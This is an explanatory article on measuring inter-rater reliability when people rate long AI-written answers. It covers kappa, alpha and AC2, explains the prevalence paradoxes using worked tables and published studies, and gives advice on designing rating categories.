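# Measuring the reliability of human ratings of long free-text answers when kappa fits poorly

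## What it means for ratings of long answers to be reliable

Inter-rater reliability is the consistency with which different people judge the same material. It matters wherever researchers turn human judgments into data, as when doctors read scans, teachers mark essays and, increasingly, people rate the long answers that AI systems write. A rater reads an answer and puts it in a category for each of several qualities, or dimensions, such as relevance, clarity or harmlessness. Developers then use the ratings to train AI systems, build safety filters and compare systems. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, point out that developers rarely test the assumption behind all these uses, which is that human judgments give a valid signal when properly combined.

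To measure reliability, researchers have two or more raters rate the same long answers without seeing each other's ratings, then measure how closely the ratings match. They compare raters with each other because there is no answer key to check the ratings against.

Suppose someone asks an AI system, "How long can I keep taking ibuprofen for a sore knee?" The first of the answer's three paragraphs sensibly advises seeing a doctor if the pain lasts more than ten days. The second goes off topic and describes how the drug came to market. The third says that people on blood thinners can take ibuprofen as usual, which is wrong and dangerous because the combination raises the risk of bleeding. Using a codebook (the task's written definitions, rules and examples), two raters separately score the answer's relevance and clarity from 1 to 5 and label it harmless or harmful. Both give it 5 for clarity.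 Their relevance scores differ by one point, with a 4 from Rater A and a 3 from Rater B. They disagree on harmlessness, the dimension that matters most to the person asking, with Rater A labeling the answer harmless and Rater B labeling it harmful.

### Agreement, reliability and validity

Both raters in this example gave clarity a 5, so they agree on it. Reliability is a different property, although *Developments in the field of reliability and agreement studies* (Pittelkow, Mönch and colleagues, 2026) notes that people often use the two words interchangeably. The paper takes its definitions from the reporting guidelines for health measurement, which define agreement as the degree to which ratings are identical and reliability as the ability of a measurement to tell objects apart. Reliability is expressed as the share of the total variation in ratings that comes from differences between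 the objects.

Agreement and reliability can differ sharply. If both raters give all 100 answers a 5 for clarity, they agree perfectly, but their ratings can't distinguish a clear answer from a muddled one. If Rater B instead always scores clarity exactly one point below Rater A, they never agree, but they rank the answers in the same order. A developer who only wants to know which answers are clearest could use either rater's scores.

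Reliability in this sense depends on the answers as well as the raters. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025) explain in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* that the same amount of rating error lowers reliability more when the objects being rated barely differ from one another. Two raters of fixed skill will therefore look more reliable on a mixture of good and terrible answers than on a set where every answer is decent.

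Fields use the word "reliable" differently, which causes some confusion. In computational linguistics, Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, call ratings reliable when raters agree as much as the study's purpose requires, so agreement is the evidence for reliability. Statisticians introduced kappa as a measure of agreement, but Vanbelle and colleagues report that for two-category ratings its usual versions are very close to the intraclass correlation, the standard measure of reliability in the other sense, which is how well ratings tell objects apart. A researcher who reports kappa as agreement is therefore reporting a number that also depends on how varied the answers are, and this causes much of the trouble with kappa.

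Validity, unlike reliability, concerns whether the ratings capture the intended quality. If neither rater of the ibuprofen answer knows about the interaction with blood thinners and both call the answer harmless, they agree, and would probably agree again next week, but both are wrong. The codebook can cause the same problem even when the raters know their subject. *Modernizing Ground Truth* (Thomas, Borchers and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a codebook that reduces student engagement to raising hands. Observers using it may agree almost perfectly and still miss every student who is quietly absorbed. Similarly, raters using a harmlessness codebook that listed only insults and threats would miss the danger in the ibuprofen answer.

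No agreement statistic can reveal an error of this kind, because these statistics only compare raters with other raters. Checking validity takes outside evidence. Thomas and colleagues suggest, among other things, testing whether the labels predict the outcome they should predict. Artstein and Poesio still treat reliability as a prerequisite for validity, arguing that if raters are inconsistent, either some of them are wrong or the categories do not suit the material.

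### Correcting agreement for chance

The simplest measure is exact agreement, or percent agreement, which is the share of answers that both raters put in the same category. It is hard to interpret on its own because raters who paid no attention would still match some of the time. Two raters who pick at random among equally likely categories match on average on half the answers if there are two categories, and on a third if there are three. An exact agreement of 0.60 is therefore not much better than chance on a harmless/harmful question, but well above chance on a question with three options. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), an overview of agreement measures for language data, likewise says that the figure is corrected because raw agreement alone can overestimate reliability.

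The usual correction is a fraction:

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The denominator is the most agreement beyond chance that raters could reach, and the numerator is the agreement beyond chance that they did reach. The result is 1 when the raters always match, 0 when they match exactly as often as chance predicts, and negative when they match less often than that. Vanbelle and colleagues find the coefficient easier to read in terms of disagreement, because 1 minus the coefficient is the observed disagreement as a fraction of the disagreement expected by chance.

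Chance-corrected coefficients depend on a term for chance agreement, which nobody can observe. This term has to come from a model of how raters would assign categories without judging the answers, and the common coefficients use different models.

Cohen's kappa compares two raters and corrects for the agreement expected by chance, meaning how often they would agree if each used each category as often as they actually did but assigned categories without regard to the answers. This chance agreement is calculated by multiplying the share of answers that Rater A put in each category by the share that Rater B put there, then adding up the products.

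Fleiss' kappa works for any number of raters. Observed agreement is the share of rater pairs that match. If two raters call an answer harmless and a third calls it harmful, one pair in three agrees. Chance agreement is calculated by pooling all the ratings and assuming that every rater draws at random from that pool, so it equals the sum of the squares of each category's share. Despite its name, Fleiss' kappa generalises Scott's pi, an older two-rater coefficient, rather than Cohen's kappa, so the two kappas can give different values even for the same pair of raters.

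Krippendorff's alpha also pools the ratings, but it is based on disagreement. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it as 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. Expected disagreement includes a small correction for sample size, which shrinks as the number of ratings grows. Alpha works with any number of raters and with missing ratings, and it can count large disagreements as worse than small ones. One of Krippendorff's worked examples has four raters and 12 items, with 7 of the 48 possible ratings missing. Alpha rises from 0.743 when the categories are treated as names to 0.815 when they are treated as ranks and 0.849 when they are treated as numbers on an evenly spaced scale, because most of the disagreements are between neighbouring values.

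In a balanced example, two raters judge 100 answers as harmless or harmful. Both call 47 harmless and another 47 harmful. They disagree on the remaining 6, of which each rater calls 3 harmless and 3 harmful.

| | Rater B: harmless | Rater B: harmful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: harmless | 47 | 3 | 50 |
| Rater A: harmful | 3 | 47 | 50 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Observed agreement is (47 + 47) / 100 = 0.94. Each rater used each category for half the answers, so Cohen's chance term is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50. Kappa is then (0.94 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.88. Equivalently, the raters disagree on 6% of the answers and would be expected to disagree on 50% by chance, so kappa is 1 − 0.06 / 0.50 = 0.88.

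Fleiss' kappa has the same value here, because the pool of 200 ratings also divides evenly between the two categories. Krippendorff gives a short formula for alpha with two raters and two categories. It multiplies the number of split answers by one less than the number of ratings, divides by the product of the two category totals, and subtracts the result from 1. Here, alpha is 1 − (199 × 6) / (100 × 100), or 0.881.

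The coefficients differ when raters use the categories at different rates, though often not by much. In an example from Vanbelle and colleagues, two obstetricians each labelled the same 20 fetal heart-rate recordings as normal or abnormal. One labelled 6 abnormal and the other 9, and they agreed on 17. Cohen's chance term is 0.52 and the pooled one is 0.53, which gives kappas of 0.69 and 0.68. Artstein and Poesio expect the coefficients to be close whenever agreement is high, because raters who mostly agree must use the categories at similar rates. Skew, the concentration of most ratings in one category, has a far larger effect. In *BAIT* (2026), a benchmark of bias triggers in news, two annotators agreed about one rare trigger in 45 of 50 articles, but kappa was only 0.23.

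### Why long answers are hard to rate

This arithmetic applies to answers of any length, but long answers are harder to judge. In *CQA-Eval*, a study of physicians' ratings of answers to patients' questions, Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025) observe that a long answer can mix correct and incorrect statements, safe and unsafe advice, and relevant and irrelevant detail, all of which a single score has to cover. In the ibuprofen example, Rater A may have judged the answer as a whole and found it mostly sound, while Rater B may have based the score on one dangerous sentence. Both could have read the answer correctly and still disagreed, because the codebook didn't specify which approach to use.

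Long answers also demand more attention and knowledge from raters. *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering* (2021) reports interviews with its raters, mostly computer science graduate students, who judged paragraph-long answers to questions on history, biology, politics and many other subjects. They found the length challenging, took about two minutes for each pair of answers, and often did not know the topic well enough to assess correctness. Specialists also disagree with each other. When medical annotators chose the better of two answers for *A Benchmark for Long-Form Medical Question Answering* (2024), most of their disagreements were between a preference and a tie rather than between opposite preferences. Measures of exact agreement count both kinds of disagreement equally.

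More than one rating may also be right, and Artstein and Poesio's choice between mistaken raters and unsuitable categories fits this case badly. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) argue that rating tasks with several correct answers are very common, and that helpfulness and toxicity are typical examples. They split the variation in human ratings into differences of interpretation, lapses of attention, and an effect of forced choice. Forced choice can make raters disagree even when they hold the same opinion. If two raters both think that "harmless" and "harmful" are reasonable, but each must choose one and does so at random, they will disagree half the time.

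Jafari and colleagues offer the most striking evidence for differences of interpretation. Three certified psychiatrists used a shared, calibrated rubric to rate 360 AI answers to invented mental health prompts. The intraclass correlation ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across the dimensions, which is poor by the usual standards, and disagreement was greatest on suicide and self-harm. In interviews, the psychiatrists described coherent but incompatible approaches: one prioritized safety, another keeping the person engaged, and the third cultural context. Their ratings also differed in consistent directions, by as much as 1.69 points on a five-point scale. This suggests that carelessness was not the cause, but a habitually strict rater would produce much the same pattern, so the evidence for conflicting clinical philosophies comes mainly from the interviews. The study shows that qualified people can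 disagree in this way, but three raters are too few to establish how often they do.

More experts would help to answer that, but experts are scarce and their ratings take a long time. The physicians who worked for Bologna and colleagues needed about 239 seconds to rate one answer as a whole, so three ratings for each of the study's 300 answers would take around 60 hours. Many studies are smaller, and two of the earlier clinical datasets that Bologna and colleagues list have only 100 and 140 answers. Small samples leave the coefficients uncertain. For the two obstetricians with 20 recordings, Vanbelle and colleagues put the 95% confidence interval around the kappa of 0.69 at 0.38 to 1.00, which spans mediocre to perfect agreement. They calculate that three raters would need 144 recordings to estimate an exact agreement of about 0.80 to within 0.05 either way, if roughly a third of the recordings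 were abnormal. At the physicians' pace, three ratings for each of 144 long medical answers would take about 29 hours.

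## Testing whether kappa misrepresents the agreement

A low kappa sometimes means that the raters applied the codebook differently. It can also occur when nearly every answer belongs in one category, even if the raters are careful. A developer needs to know which has happened before deciding whether to rewrite the codebook or collect more answers. They can usually tell from the counts used to calculate kappa, or at least see that the sample is too small to tell.

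### The same agreement with a lower kappa

Suppose the two raters who agreed on 94 of 100 answers in the balanced example judge another 100 answers from a system that rarely writes anything harmful.

| | Rater B: harmless | Rater B: harmful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: harmless | 92 | 3 | 95 |
| Rater A: harmful | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Total | 95 | 5 | 100 |

They again agree on 94 answers and disagree on 6. But each rater now calls 95 answers harmless, so Cohen's chance term rises from 0.50 to 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905. Kappa is (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) = 0.37, compared with 0.88 for the balanced table. Kappa falls because the same 6 disagreements are now compared with the 9.5 expected by chance, rather than 50. Krippendorff's alpha is also 0.37, so switching to it would not help.

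The lower kappa is also much less certain. The usual large-sample formula gives a rough 95% confidence interval of −0.03 to 0.77 for the skewed table and 0.79 to 0.97 for the balanced one. If one rater had changed their label for one of the eight answers that at least one rater called harmful, kappa could have been as low as 0.19 or as high as 0.52. A similar change in the balanced table moves kappa only to 0.86 or 0.90.

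### The two paradoxes

Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti described this problem in 1990 as one of two paradoxes of kappa. Both paradoxes concern tables with two raters and two categories, which *Paradoxical Behaviors of Cohen's Kappa* also examines. In the first, kappa is low despite high agreement because most ratings fall in one category.

Kappa can misrepresent agreement because it depends on the proportion of answers that truly belong in each category, as the University of York's *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* points out. Two raters who each label 95% of harmful answers and 95% of harmless answers correctly, and whose mistakes are independent, agree on 90.5% of answers whatever proportion is harmful. But their kappa is 0.81 if half the answers are harmful, 0.45 if 5% are, and 0.14 if 1% are.

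Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, say the problem starts when one category covers more than 60% of cases. That cutoff is cautious for raters this accurate, whose kappa would still be 0.80 at 60% and 0.61 at 90%. Safety ratings are often far more lopsided. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) gives the example of judges who almost always answer "no" when asked whether a system refused a request.

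The clearest example from real data compares the same judges on different material. In *Code as a Weapon* (2026), five judges labelled prompts from eight collections, as part of a test of whether coding models comply with malicious requests. In four of the collections, more than 99% of the prompts got the same label, and kappa was close to 0 even though the judges agreed on essentially every prompt. On the collections with a mix of labels, the same judges' kappas were substantial to almost perfect on the usual scale, so poor judgment can't easily explain the values near 0.

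The second paradox is that kappa can be higher for raters who use the categories at different rates than for raters whose rates match, although one would expect it to be lower. In the following example, two raters decide whether each of 100 answers is clear.

| Answers each rater calls clear | Both say clear | Only A says clear | Only B says clear | Both say unclear | Exact agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
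|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 70, B: 70 | 50 | 20 | 20 | 10 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.05 |
| A: 70, B: 30 | 30 | 40 | 0 | 30 | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.31 |

Exact agreement is 0.60 in both rows. Kappa is higher in the second row because raters with opposite habits would match less often by chance. This is partly reasonable, since Rater B is simply stricter there and never calls an answer clear that Rater A calls unclear. But the higher kappa does not show that Rater B calls 40 fewer answers clear than Rater A does, a difference a developer would want to find in a pilot.

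Small mismatches also raise kappa, but by less. If all six disagreements in the skewed harmlessness table ran in one direction, kappa would rise from 0.37 to 0.38.

One proposed repair adjusts kappa for the highest value that the raters' category shares allow. Feinstein and Cicchetti found that this adjustment fixed neither paradox and seemed to worsen the second. The clarity example supports their finding. Dividing kappa by its maximum leaves the first row at 0.05 but raises the second to a perfect 1, because raters with shares of 70 and 30 could not have agreed on more than 60 answers.

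### When a rater uses only one category

If both raters call all 100 answers harmless, observed and chance agreement are both 1, so kappa is 0 divided by 0, which is undefined. If only one rater calls everything harmless, kappa is 0 however closely the other rater matches, because observed and chance agreement are equal.

Both cases occur in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), for which two raters checked 100 altered descriptions of moral conflicts. Both raters said that every alteration preserved the core conflict, so kappa was undefined. One rater said that all 100 alterations had changed the intended feature and the other said that 98 had, which gave 98% agreement and a kappa of 0.00.

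The paper lists an alpha of 1.00 for the case where kappa is undefined, but alpha's formula also divides by zero there, so that value is a convention and not a measurement. Including it raises the paper's average alpha from 0.05 over the other four dimensions to 0.24 over all five.

Two more rows from the same study show how much kappa can depend on one item. On both semantic coherence and the overall pass mark, one rater said yes 99 times and the other 95. Kappa was 0.32 for coherence and −0.02 for the pass mark. The percentages imply that the raters both said "no" to the same item once on coherence and never on the pass mark, which accounts for the whole difference in kappa.

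The paper attributes the general pattern to the kappa paradox, but that doesn't explain every row. When asked whether the alteration had introduced unintended changes, one rater said yes 19 times and the other 8 times, with 75% agreement and a kappa of −0.04. The raters therefore flagged 26 different items between them and agreed on only one. Two people flagging items at random at those rates would agree on one or two. The low kappa here reflects real disagreement about what counted as an unintended change, so a clearer definition would help more than another statistic.

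### Two tax experts and 28 legal issues

In *From Judgments to Issues*, Piccioli, Santin and colleagues (2026) report an unusually complete case of kappa failing on ratings of text. They used a language model, DeepSeek V3, to split Italian tax-court judgments into legal issues and write up each one, including the question, the facts, the judge's reasoning, the outcome and a summary. Two experts with doctorates in tax law then rated the results.

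The experts prepared in two rounds, using judgments that were not in the test. In the first, they read 10 judgments together alongside the model's output, discussed the ambiguous cases and agreed on how to score. In the second, they independently rated 10 more, discussed their disagreements and wrote the final guidelines.

The test used 50 judgments drawn at random from 328,605. Both experts rated the same 20 without seeing each other's work and divided the other 30 equally. For each judgment, an expert first listed the legal issues without looking at the model's list, then matched the two lists and rated only the issues that were in the judgment. The model listed 30 issues in the 20 shared judgments. Both experts rejected the same 2, which left 28 to rate on nine dimensions from 1 to 5.

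The results below include two versions of kappa that give partial credit for near agreement. Linearly weighted kappa counts each disagreement in proportion to the distance between the ratings, and quadratically weighted kappa counts it in proportion to the square of that distance. AC2 also gives partial credit, but its estimate of chance agreement shrinks as ratings become more skewed.

| Dimension | Exact agreement | Within-one agreement | AC2 | Kappa, linear | Kappa, quadratic |
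|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue: generality | 64.3% | 92.9% | 0.93 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Issue: legal language | 89.3% | 100% | 0.99 | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| Summary: correctness | 85.7% | 96.4% | 0.97 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| Summary: form | 78.6% | 100% | 0.98 | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Summary: completeness | 85.7% | 92.9% | 0.97 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Summary: satisfaction | 85.7% | 92.9% | 0.97 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Facts: satisfaction | 82.1% | 89.3% | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
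| Reasoning: satisfaction | 89.3% | 92.9% | 0.98 | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| Outcome: satisfaction | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | undefined | undefined |

The experts agreed least often on generality, which is whether the model framed the issue too narrowly or too broadly. Yet generality had one of the higher kappas, because its scores varied more. On summary form, the experts never differed by more than a point, but kappa was negative.

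The reported averages of 4.86 and 4.93 for summary form are compatible with only one breakdown of the scores. Both experts gave 22 summaries a 5. They disagreed on the other six: one expert gave a 4 to four of them, and the other gave a 4 to the remaining two. If both had given a 4 to one of the same summaries, without changing how many 4s each gave, kappa would have been 0.26 instead of −0.11. If they had assigned their 4s at random, they would still have shared none about 73% of the time. The negative kappa is therefore very weak evidence that the experts see form differently.

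Piccioli and colleagues conclude that AC2 represents the agreement more faithfully, and that kappa in such cases measures how rare disagreements are rather than how substantial they are. This is largely right for summary form, since the difference between a 4 and a 5 on a well-written summary hardly matters. But their ratings of legal language suggest that kappa still carried some information. AC2 is almost the same for the two dimensions, at 0.99 and 0.98, while linear kappa is 0.63 for legal language and −0.11 for form. The averages for legal language imply that whenever the first expert scored an issue below 5, the second did too. On form, the two experts never scored the same issue below 5. AC2 alone would not show this difference, though the difference rests on a handful of scores.

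Another part of the study gives better evidence about the experts, who counted how many of the model's stated reasons for citing a law or case were faithful to the judgment. These counts were well spread, and kappa was 0.91 with linear weights and 0.85 with quadratic weights. Like the judges in *Code as a Weapon*, the experts had a high kappa when the material varied, but they could agree on whether a citation is faithful and still disagree on style.

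Kappa was undefined for outcomes because both experts gave every shared outcome a 5. The average over all 50 judgments was 4.89, so some outcomes in the judgments that only one expert rated scored lower. Having both experts rate more of the judgments would probably have produced the variation that kappa needs.

### The case for taking a low kappa seriously

*Clinicians are right not to like Cohen’s κ* reports that people who use kappa have long disliked getting a low value when raters nearly always agree. Defenders of chance-corrected coefficients reply that the low value reflects something true about the data. Krippendorff argues that ratings that hardly vary contain little information about reliability, and has proposed reporting the amount of information beside the coefficient, much as one reports the power of a statistical test. Raters who all call 100 answers harmless might be excellent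 judges or might not have read the answers, and their perfect agreement is consistent with either.

The argument depends on what a reliability study is for. Krippendorff's guide to coding with the software ATLAS.ti makes replicability the main goal. If a developer wants to know whether other raters could apply the codebook to future answers, including harmful ones, they learn very little from a sample with no harmful answers.

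*Kappa coefficients in medical research* (Kraemer, Periyakoil and Noda, 2002) describes kappas as measures of correlation between categorical variables. On that view, the first paradox is hardly a paradox, because correlations usually weaken when nearly all the answers are alike.

When harmful answers are rare, a low kappa can understate the raters' skill but still correctly reflect that their labels are less useful. For the two imaginary raters who are each 95% accurate, kappa falls from 0.81 to 0.14 as harmful answers become rarer. Critics can fairly object that the raters' skill stays the same, but their "harmful" labels become less reliable. When half the answers are harmful, 95% of the answers that a rater calls harmful really are. That share falls to 50% when 5% of answers are harmful, and to 16% when 1% are. If a developer used the labels from the last case to build a filter, most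 of its examples of harmful answers would be false alarms.

*Explanation Needs in App Reviews* (Unterbusch, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the difference. Pairs of raters decided whether each of 485 app reviews expressed a need for an explanation. They agreed that 448 did not and that 13 did. They disagreed on the other 24, with one rater seeing a need in 17 and the other in 7. Exact agreement was 95%, kappa was 0.495, and AC1, the version of AC2 without partial credit, was 0.945. Unterbusch and colleagues attributed the low kappa to the paradox and called the agreement nearly perfect.

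That conclusion is too generous for their purpose, which was to train a classifier to find the rare reviews. Of the 37 reviews that at least one rater flagged, both flagged only 13. That is still far more than the roughly one expected by chance, so the raters clearly shared some idea of what they were looking for. "Moderate", the usual label for a kappa of 0.495, describes this agreement better than "nearly perfect".

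The same applies when the rare categories still contain many cases. *Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses* (2026) compares the stage at which OpenAI's and Anthropic's models failed in 7,763 commercial recommendation cases. The stages matched in 95.1% of cases, but 93.0% would be expected to match by chance, so kappa was 0.29. The comparison involved no human raters, but kappa is calculated the same way. The paper calls kappa the more honest figure, and the counts support this. OpenAI's models had 251 failures outside the dominant stage and Anthropic's had 306, too many for one or two unlucky cases to explain the result.

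Skew can also come from the raters themselves. Zec and colleagues asked three evaluators to classify 57 clinical trials. On the type of study design, observed agreement was 0.719 and kappa 0.230, with most trials labelled "parallel". Zec and colleagues recommend using AC1 routinely, and it gives a higher value here, 0.781. But they also say that the evaluators lacked the expertise to recognize the less common designs. If so, part of the agreement came from shared ignorance, and the low kappa was a useful warning. For the unit of randomization, agreement was 0.842 and kappa 0.042, but one evaluator never used the rarer category and the others used it only 4 and 6 times. The confidence interval for kappa ran from −1 to 1, so kappa supported no conclusion.

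This also limits the defence. Having too little evidence that raters can recognize bad answers doesn't mean they can't. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs Do Not Guarantee* (2025) compares three AI models that almost never marked an answer as positive in one category, and treats their low kappas as proof that the models disagree about which answers to mark. Kappa alone doesn't prove this. The models may well disagree, but with few positive labels the reader needs the counts to know.

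### Diagnosing a low kappa

Reporting exact agreement next to kappa is a sensible start, but it won't show why kappa is low. If the raters in the skewed example had agreed on 94 harmless answers and no harmful ones, exact agreement would still be 0.94, but kappa would be −0.03. The following steps work for a pilot or for finished ratings.

1. **Print the cross-table for each pair of raters and each dimension.** Averages across dimensions can hide an undefined value or a single dimension with serious disagreement. For a five-point scale, print all 25 cells, since a split between 4 and 5 is a different problem from a split between 1 and 5.

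2. **Count the rare category.** Note how many answers both raters put there and how many only one did. Then change one label and recalculate kappa. If that is enough to change the conclusion, as it was for summary form in the tax study, the sample can't show whether the raters agree on rare cases.

3. **Compare the raters' category shares.** A large gap suggests that one rater is stricter, even if kappa looks acceptable. *Exposía* (2026), a study of ratings of student research proposals, separates this problem from skew. On one criterion, alpha was near zero and one group of raters scored about 0.31 points lower on average than the other, mostly by giving a 1 where the other gave a 2. Such raters need to agree on where the boundary lies. If the shares match but the raters flag different answers, the definition itself is the likelier culprit.

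4. **Decide what the ratings can support.** If there are plenty of rare cases and the raters seldom agree on them, treat the low kappa as real and revise the codebook or the training. If there are very few, report the counts, leave the question open and have both raters judge more answers that are likely to be bad. If everyone used one category, report kappa as undefined, not as 0 or 1.

For that extra round, the University at Buffalo's *Effect of "Prevalence" on Kappa* recommends balancing the positive and negative cases. A balanced set is a much better test of whether raters can recognize a harmful answer, but it doesn't represent the answers that the system normally produces. *Some common errors of experimental design, interpretation and inference in agreement studies*, by Erdmann, De Mast and Warrens, warns that non-random samples can substantially bias estimates of agreement. The developer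 should therefore calculate kappa separately for the balanced set and the ordinary sample.

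## Choosing the rating categories and the unit to rate

Collecting more harmful answers helps only if the raters mean the same thing by "harmful", so the codebook must define the term before rating starts. It must also set the number of rating categories and whether raters judge each answer as a whole or sentence by sentence. These choices can change agreement a great deal, and some raise it without improving the raters' judgment.

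### Defining each dimension

A definition is good enough when two strangers who have only the codebook apply it the same way. One-line definitions are rarely good enough. Lee, DeLucia and colleagues (2023), in *Common Law Annotations*, gave six pairs of researchers the same short definition of "information content", the amount of information that a chatbot's reply conveys. One pair took this to mean how specific the reply was, while another looked at how many sentences it had and whether its facts were right.

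Raters can also interpret "relevance" differently. The definition that Bologna and colleagues gave their physicians requires that an answer address every concern in the question, provide the requested details, and contain nothing unrelated. A complete answer can fail by including unrelated material, and a terse one by ignoring half the question. A single score doesn't distinguish these failures, and two raters may weigh them differently. It is cleaner to limit relevance to what the answer contains and to rate what it leaves out as a separate dimension, completeness.

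Clarity depends on who is reading. A pharmacist would find "avoid concurrent anticoagulants" clear, but many people with a sore knee would not. The codebook should specify the intended reader, and raters should judge whether an answer would be clear to that reader, even if it is clear to them.

An answer is harmless if it contains no harmful content, even if it omits a needed warning. Without its third paragraph, the ibuprofen answer would contain nothing dangerous, but it would not warn people on blood thinners. A rater who counts a missing warning as harm and one who doesn't will disagree about every such answer, however carefully they read. Bologna and colleagues rated whether an answer communicates risks instead of whether it could cause harm, because wrong information already counted against correctness. A project that needs both harmlessness and warnings should rate them separately.

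The following three-category schemes put these choices into words for medical answers.

| Dimension | Best category | Middle category | Worst category | Rule for hard cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance to the question asked | **Relevant:** answers at least part of the question, and every paragraph helps | **Partly relevant:** answers at least part of the question, but one or more paragraphs don't help | **Not relevant:** answers no part of the question | Ignore omissions |
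| Clarity for an adult with no medical training | **Clear:** the reader would know what to do after one reading | **Partly clear:** the reader would get the main advice but would have to reread or look up a detail | **Unclear:** the reader would not know what the answer advises | Ignore whether the advice is right |
| Harmlessness | **Harmless:** no statement could hurt a reader who followed it | **Mildly harmful:** a statement could cause harm that passes without treatment, but nothing worse | **Seriously harmful:** a statement could cause harm that needs treatment | The worst statement decides, and missing warnings don't count |

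Under these rules, the ibuprofen answer is partly relevant, clear and seriously harmful. The rule about the worst statement removes the most likely cause of the original disagreement, but it doesn't help a rater who has never heard that ibuprofen interacts with blood thinners.

A scheme for rating warnings also needs a "no warning needed" category. For example, Bologna and colleagues print the patient question "what causes ringworm?", and the physician's reply mentions no contraindications. Without that category, a rater has to guess whether the omission is a fault.

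Some dimensions also need differently shaped scales. In *Quantifying the Influence of Evaluation Aspects on Long-Form Response Assessment* (Kamoda, Asai and colleagues, 2025), three crowd workers rated each of 1,200 answers to 300 questions from the Reddit forum Explain Like I'm Five. They rated factual accuracy from 0 to 3, because a long answer makes many claims and a yes or no can't describe one that is mostly accurate. They rated the amount of information from −1 (not enough) to 1 (too much), with 0 as the ideal, and used the same kind of scale for formality. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.74 overall. Averages can mislead when the ideal is in the middle of the scale, because a rating of −1 and a rating of 1 average to the ideal score even though both raters found a fault.

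The same workers also rated how acceptable each answer was overall. A weighted sum of the three dimensions predicted that rating with a correlation of 0.85 on answers that Kamoda and colleagues held back for testing. Accuracy carried nearly three times the weight of the amount of information and six times that of formality. A few well-chosen dimensions may therefore capture most of an overall judgment, although a first impression could have influenced all four ratings and inflated the correlation.

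Some plausible dimensions are not worth rating. In *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury used automated tools to score pairs of long answers on nine dimensions, then tested which scores predicted the answer that people preferred. Coherence and completeness were the best predictors. Relevance had a negative weight, perhaps because the two answers were usually about equally relevant. If a pilot shows that nearly every answer is relevant, rating relevance in the full study will mostly produce the skewed tables that make kappa hard to interpret.

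### Choosing the number of categories

Merging two categories can never lower exact agreement, because raters who chose the same category still match and some who chose different ones may now match too.

| | Rater B: clear | Rater B: partly clear | Rater B: unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: clear | 48 | 14 | 0 |
| Rater A: partly clear | 14 | 4 | 1 |
| Rater A: unclear | 0 | 1 | 18 |

They match on 70 answers. The researcher could then merge "partly clear" with either of its neighbours.

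| Categories | Exact agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| "Clear or partly clear" and "unclear" | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| "Clear" and "partly clear or unclear" | 0.72 | 0.41 |

The raters' judgments haven't changed, yet kappa has gone from mediocre to excellent in one case and slipped in the other. Warrens (2010) showed that this pattern is general in *Cohen's kappa can always be increased and decreased by combining categories*. Switching to a coefficient with a fixed chance term doesn't solve the problem. According to *The effect of combining categories on Bennett, Alpert and Goldstein's S* (2012), at least one merger always raises S, a close relative of Randolph's kappa. A researcher who tries mergers after seeing the ratings can therefore almost always find one that looks better. The protocol should specify in advance which categories will be merged, and why.

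Merging clear and partly clear answers into one category also discards information. The kappa of 0.94 doesn't show that these raters can't agree on which answers are only partly clear, even though they can tell unclear answers from the rest. This doesn't matter if the developer only wants to block unclear answers, but the merged ratings can't show whether a new version of the system has turned partly clear answers into clear ones.

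Bologna and colleagues merged their physicians' five categories into three, counting "partially agree" as "agree" and "partially disagree" as "disagree", because they judged that the finer distinctions added variability but no value. *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared three categories with two for rating long reports by AI research tools. Nine experts and three AI judges marked each requirement as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied. Agreement between the experts and the AI judges, measured by an F1 score that weights each category equally, rose from 0.53–0.57 to 0.72–0.76 when "partially satisfied" was counted as "not satisfied".

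Sharma and colleagues conclude that partial credit adds ambiguity without helping to tell reports apart. The rise in agreement is weak evidence for this, since removing a contested category would probably raise agreement anyway. Their better evidence is that the three research tools ranked in the same order under both schemes, with slightly larger gaps under two categories. But three tools is a small sample, and a developer comparing two versions of the same tool might well need the middle category.

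Evidence on longer scales comes mainly from AI judges. In *PersistBench* (2026), a test of how language models use stored memories, three AI judges gave exactly the same score 40% of the time on a five-point scale and 6.7% of the time on a nine-point one. *PersistBench* kept five points for its two safety categories, where degrees of severity mattered, but used three for helpful uses of memory because its pilot raters could not reliably confirm distinctions finer than failure, partial success and success. In *Autorubric* (2026), an AI judge using ordered scales matched the reference score on 44% of ratings and came within one step on 87%. It also avoided the intermediate categories. If human raters in a pilot avoid them too, the extra steps add little except near misses.

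For most dimensions of long answers, three categories are a sensible start. Two are enough when the ratings are used for a yes/no decision, such as whether to block an answer. Five make sense when the steps correspond to real differences and a pilot shows that raters use all of them. When in doubt, collecting finer ratings is safer because a researcher can merge categories later but can't split them.

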